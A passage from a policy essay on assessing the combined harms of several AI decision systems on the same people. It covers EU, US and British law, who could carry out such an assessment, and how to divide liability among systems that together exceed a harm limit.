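The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. In the EU, the warehouse worker's benefits agency would have to write an assessment, but the warehouse and the car insurer would not. The landlord would have to write one if the tenant score counted as a credit score or the flat counted as a public service.

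Like the Act's other rules for such high-risk uses, this duty now starts on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring model for years without assessing it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

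The Act offers one way to see several systems at once. Deployers must send their assessment results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request these results if they need them for their work. A commission could collect every assessment that lists disabled benefit claimants as an affected group and look for overlaps. It has no duty to do so, and its collection would lack assessments from most private employers and landlords.

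Under the systemic-risk duties, which have applied since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks from those models. The 2026 amendments did not change that date. The duties could arguably cover a language model that rejects the same applicants at hundreds of employers. They would not cover the joint effect of four unrelated products, and most tenant scores and fraud checks do not come from such models.

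### New York City and the US states

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance describes a vendor giving the auditor pooled data from several employers. If those data identified applicants, the auditor could count the people every employer had rejected, but the law requires only a comparison of selection rates between groups. They also cite research finding that the law had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

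State laws have similar limits. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, but the law applies to each employer's decisions separately. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of separate refusals by different systems would fall outside that definition.

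### The British equality duty

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality for groups defined by characteristics such as disability, race and sex. Meers argues that this duty includes considering cumulative impact, at least when a single government department introduces a package of measures that is likely to affect the same protected group.

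The argument relies on two requirements that courts have already accepted. First, an authority must inform itself properly before it decides, and must obtain any relevant information it lacks. The Court of Appeal applied this in 2020 to police use of facial recognition, where it expected the force to make reasonable enquiries about effects it did not yet know. Second, an authority must have a rigorous appreciation of a decision's potential impact. Meers reasons that a department cannot have this if it assesses interacting measures as though each existed alone.

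The only court to consider a duty to assess cumulative effects rejected it. In 2010 the Fawcett Society, a women's rights charity, challenged the government's entire budget after calculating that £5.7 billion of £8.1 billion in cuts would come from women. The judge found that the budget's variety and tight timetable made an overall assessment particularly difficult, and that the government could lawfully consider the effects item by item. Meers responds that many departments contribute to a budget, whereas welfare reforms usually come from one. The judge also assumed that an item-by-item analysis could reveal the effects on equality, which it cannot do when the items interact. The distinction between budgets and welfare reforms is reasonable, but no court had tested it when Meers wrote in 2022.

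If Meers is right, a department that already used AI to detect fraud, assess disability claims and recover debts would have to consider all three systems before adding a fourth that affected disabled claimants. The duty would still not cover private landlords, employers or insurers unless they carried out public functions. Poverty is not a protected characteristic, so low-income tenants would benefit only if they also belonged to a protected group. The duty also concerns how an authority decides, so a department could study the joint harm carefully and still go ahead, and a judge could not overturn its decision merely for giving equality too little weight.

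### Who could carry out the assessment

A company cannot assess cumulative harms alone because it does not know what its rivals or a benefits agency decided about the same people. Rivals that pooled their applicants' records to find out might breach competition law, which restricts coordination among employers. A company can also change only its own product. If it learned that tenants were close to a dangerous level of cumulative harm, it could not stop an insurer from raising their premiums the next month.

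Public agencies also lack the data to trace an applicant from one employer to the next, because large US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government each year only as totals. Bommasani and colleagues add that the people whom every employer rejects may share no characteristic that discrimination law protects, which leaves agencies without clear authority to investigate. They recommend that agencies explore using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, and that legislators consider a right of access for researchers, like the one the EU created for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.

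The table compares four kinds of body that could lead an assessment. Their exact powers vary by country.

| Body | Access to data | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| National statistical office | Can often link government records on benefits, wages and housing, but has little from private vendors | None over the companies |
| Sector regulator | Can often demand records from companies in its own field | Can fine companies or order changes, but only in that field |
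| City government | Has its own benefits, housing and contract records, and direct contact with residents | Can change its own contracts and sometimes pass local rules |
| Independent institute | Has only what people and organisations agree to share, unless a law gives it access | None, but can publish findings that officials would prefer to ignore |

None of them has both the data and the power, so a workable arrangement would probably divide the job. Regulators could order companies to send records to the statistical office, which would link them and let an independent institute analyse the results with residents. One named authority would then have to respond in public by a fixed date. Otherwise the housing, employment and insurance regulators could each read the analysis and conclude that another should act. In 2015, Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission similarly called it "vital"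 for one department to be responsible for monitoring the cumulative impact of budget decisions.

### Dividing responsibility among three systems

Suppose an assessor measures three systems against a common limit of 1, as in the hazard index. System A contributes 0.4, B contributes 0.5, and C, the last to arrive, contributes 0.3. The total of 1.2 exceeds the limit, although no single system or pair does. If a regulator charges $900,000 for the breach, it could divide the bill in at least three ways.

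| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the last entrant | $0 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Share in proportion to contribution | $300,000 (33%) | $375,000 (42%) | $225,000 (25%) |
| Share by Shapley value | $300,000 (33%) | $300,000 (33%) | $300,000 (33%) |

To calculate the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, the regulator considers every order in which the systems could be added, notes which one takes the total over the limit each time, and averages the results. Here the total exceeds the limit only when all three systems are present, so the last one added always takes it over. Each system comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its share is a third.

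This rule does not always produce equal shares. If the contributions were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the two larger systems would exceed the limit without the smallest, and adding the smallest would never be what pushed the total over. The rule would therefore assign half the payment to each of the larger systems and none to the smallest, whereas proportional sharing would assign the smallest 8%.

Each rule would encourage different behaviour. Blaming the last entrant is simple, and it gives newcomers a strong reason to check what is already there. But it also rewards companies for launching early and gives B no reason to improve, even though B contributes most to the harm. New Jersey's permit law has a similar bias, since officials can refuse new facilities but not existing ones.

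Proportional sharing rewards partial improvements. If B cut its contribution to 0.4, its share would fall from 42% to 36%. Under the Shapley rule, its share would stay at a third, because it would still take all three systems to exceed the limit. The Shapley rule can also reward mergers. If A and C combined into one company contributing 0.7, they would together pay half the bill instead of two thirds.

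The rules also affect who fixes the problem. Any of the three companies could bring the total down to 1 by cutting its contribution by 0.2. Suppose this would cost A $250,000, B $500,000 and C $800,000. Under either sharing rule, A would make the cut, since that costs less than its $300,000 share. If the last entrant had to pay everything, C would spend $800,000 on its own cut unless it paid A to make the cheaper one. But if A's cut cost $350,000, no company would act alone under either sharing rule, even though the cut would save the three of them $900,000. The regulator would then have to order the cut or get the companies to share its cost.

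For most purposes, proportional sharing seems the best starting point because every reduction counts and the order of arrival does not matter. But it depends heavily on the measurements. If B's true contribution were 0.3, the total would be exactly 1 and there would be no breach to pay for.

None of these rules depends on fault. An insurer that correctly prices a risk and an agency that recovers a debt nobody owed could contribute equally to a missed rent payment. It would be fairer to make organisations pay first for the harm their own errors caused, then divide only what remains. The person harmed should not have to wait for that calculation. Many legal systems already let someone with a claim against several wrongdoers recover the full amount from one, which must then seek contributions from the others. Extending this to AI systems would protect the tenant, but the richest company would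 often have to pay first.

### What an assessment could trigger

Once a group's total exceeds the limit, a regulator could pause new deployments that affect that group. The pause should exempt replacements that lower the total. If a new system contributing 0.2 replaced B, for instance, the total would fall from 1.2 to 0.9, but a blanket pause would prevent this.

Another remedy is to let people ask for a human decision. This helps most when the official or recruiter has not seen the software's score. Bommasani and colleagues cite mixed evidence on people who use such scores. In some studies, employers who followed an algorithm's recommendations found better or less conventional applicants. In another, people who took account of an algorithm made more discriminatory judgements than people judging alone. The organisation would also need enough staff, since a six-month wait for a human decision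 would be little use to someone who needs food assistance now.

Regulators could also limit how much of a market one vendor serves. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used the hiring vendor HireVue. But a cap might not reduce shared rejections, because different vendors' models can reject the same people and one vendor's models can differ from each other. A regulator could instead make vendors report how many applicants all their models reject and offer those people another chance. At pymetrics, this could mean letting them replay the games before the 330 days are up.

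A joint appeal would help people when decisions about them arrive together or rest on the same mistake. In the earlier example of two wrongful denials in one month, a single appeal covering both, with the same success rate, would cut the average number of lasting denials from 1.2 to 0.4. The tribunal could first suspend the consequence that is hardest to reverse, such as an eviction, and send any correction to every organisation that had relied on the false finding. Legislators would have to create this kind of appeal, since a landlord, an insurer and a benefits agency normally answer to different bodies. It would be easiest to start with decisions made by one government.

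### Objections

Cost is a serious objection to making every company assess every other company's systems. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the high-risk rules, EU legislators gave a compliance burden "heavier than expected" as one reason for change. Cost is a weaker objection to one public assessment for each population, repeated every few years. When British ministers called a combined assessment of welfare reforms too complex, their own advisory committee replied that analysts could produce headline findings without a perfect study. Ministers also argued that a combined result would hide the effects of individual policies, but as Meers notes, a government can publish both. An AI assessment would need more data than the welfare studies did, so a first attempt should probably cover only a few systems.

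A review can also delay useful software. If a new tool worked as well as the one in Colorado's child protection trial, delaying it by a year could mean injuries to some children who would otherwise have been safe. Regulators could reduce this harm by pausing deployments only where a group is already over the limit, setting a deadline for the review, and allowing small trials in the meantime. They could not eliminate it, because nobody knows beforehand which systems will help.

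Assessors can usually work without a system's code, because they mainly need to know whom it judged, when and with what result. Vendors may still object that an assessment would expose trade secrets. The pymetrics study is a useful precedent, because the researchers signed agreements to protect confidential company information and the company could not edit or veto their findings. But Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results may discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, which is a good argument for a legal right of access.

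Privacy is harder to deal with. A database that links someone's refused jobs, stopped benefits and late rent would be valuable to the landlords and fraud investigators whose decisions it records. The law should therefore bar anyone from using the data for decisions about individuals, and the statistical office should publish only group results and delete the links afterwards. Existing EU rules would not be enough to allow researchers to study race or disability this way. The amended AI Act lets companies use such sensitive data to look for bias in their own systems, but only if they do not pass the data to anyone else. Researchers would need another legal basis, or they could ask volunteers for consent and accept a less representative sample. Even good safeguards only make misuse less likely, so for some groups the risk may outweigh the benefit of knowing the total harm.

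Finally, a later government can abandon the work, as the EPA did when it halted the National Academies' project. US discrimination law is also uncertain. Bias audits compare selection rates based on the theory of disparate-impact liability, which a 2025 executive order put under scrutiny. Writing the duty into a statute would protect it better than agency guidance does, though the EU's delay shows that legislators can change statutes too. Published methods and regular data collection would let outsiders continue the work after an agency stopped, as British researchers did when their government refused to assess its welfare reforms as a whole. But outsiders could not order a remedy, and they would lose access to company records if the law granting it were repealed.
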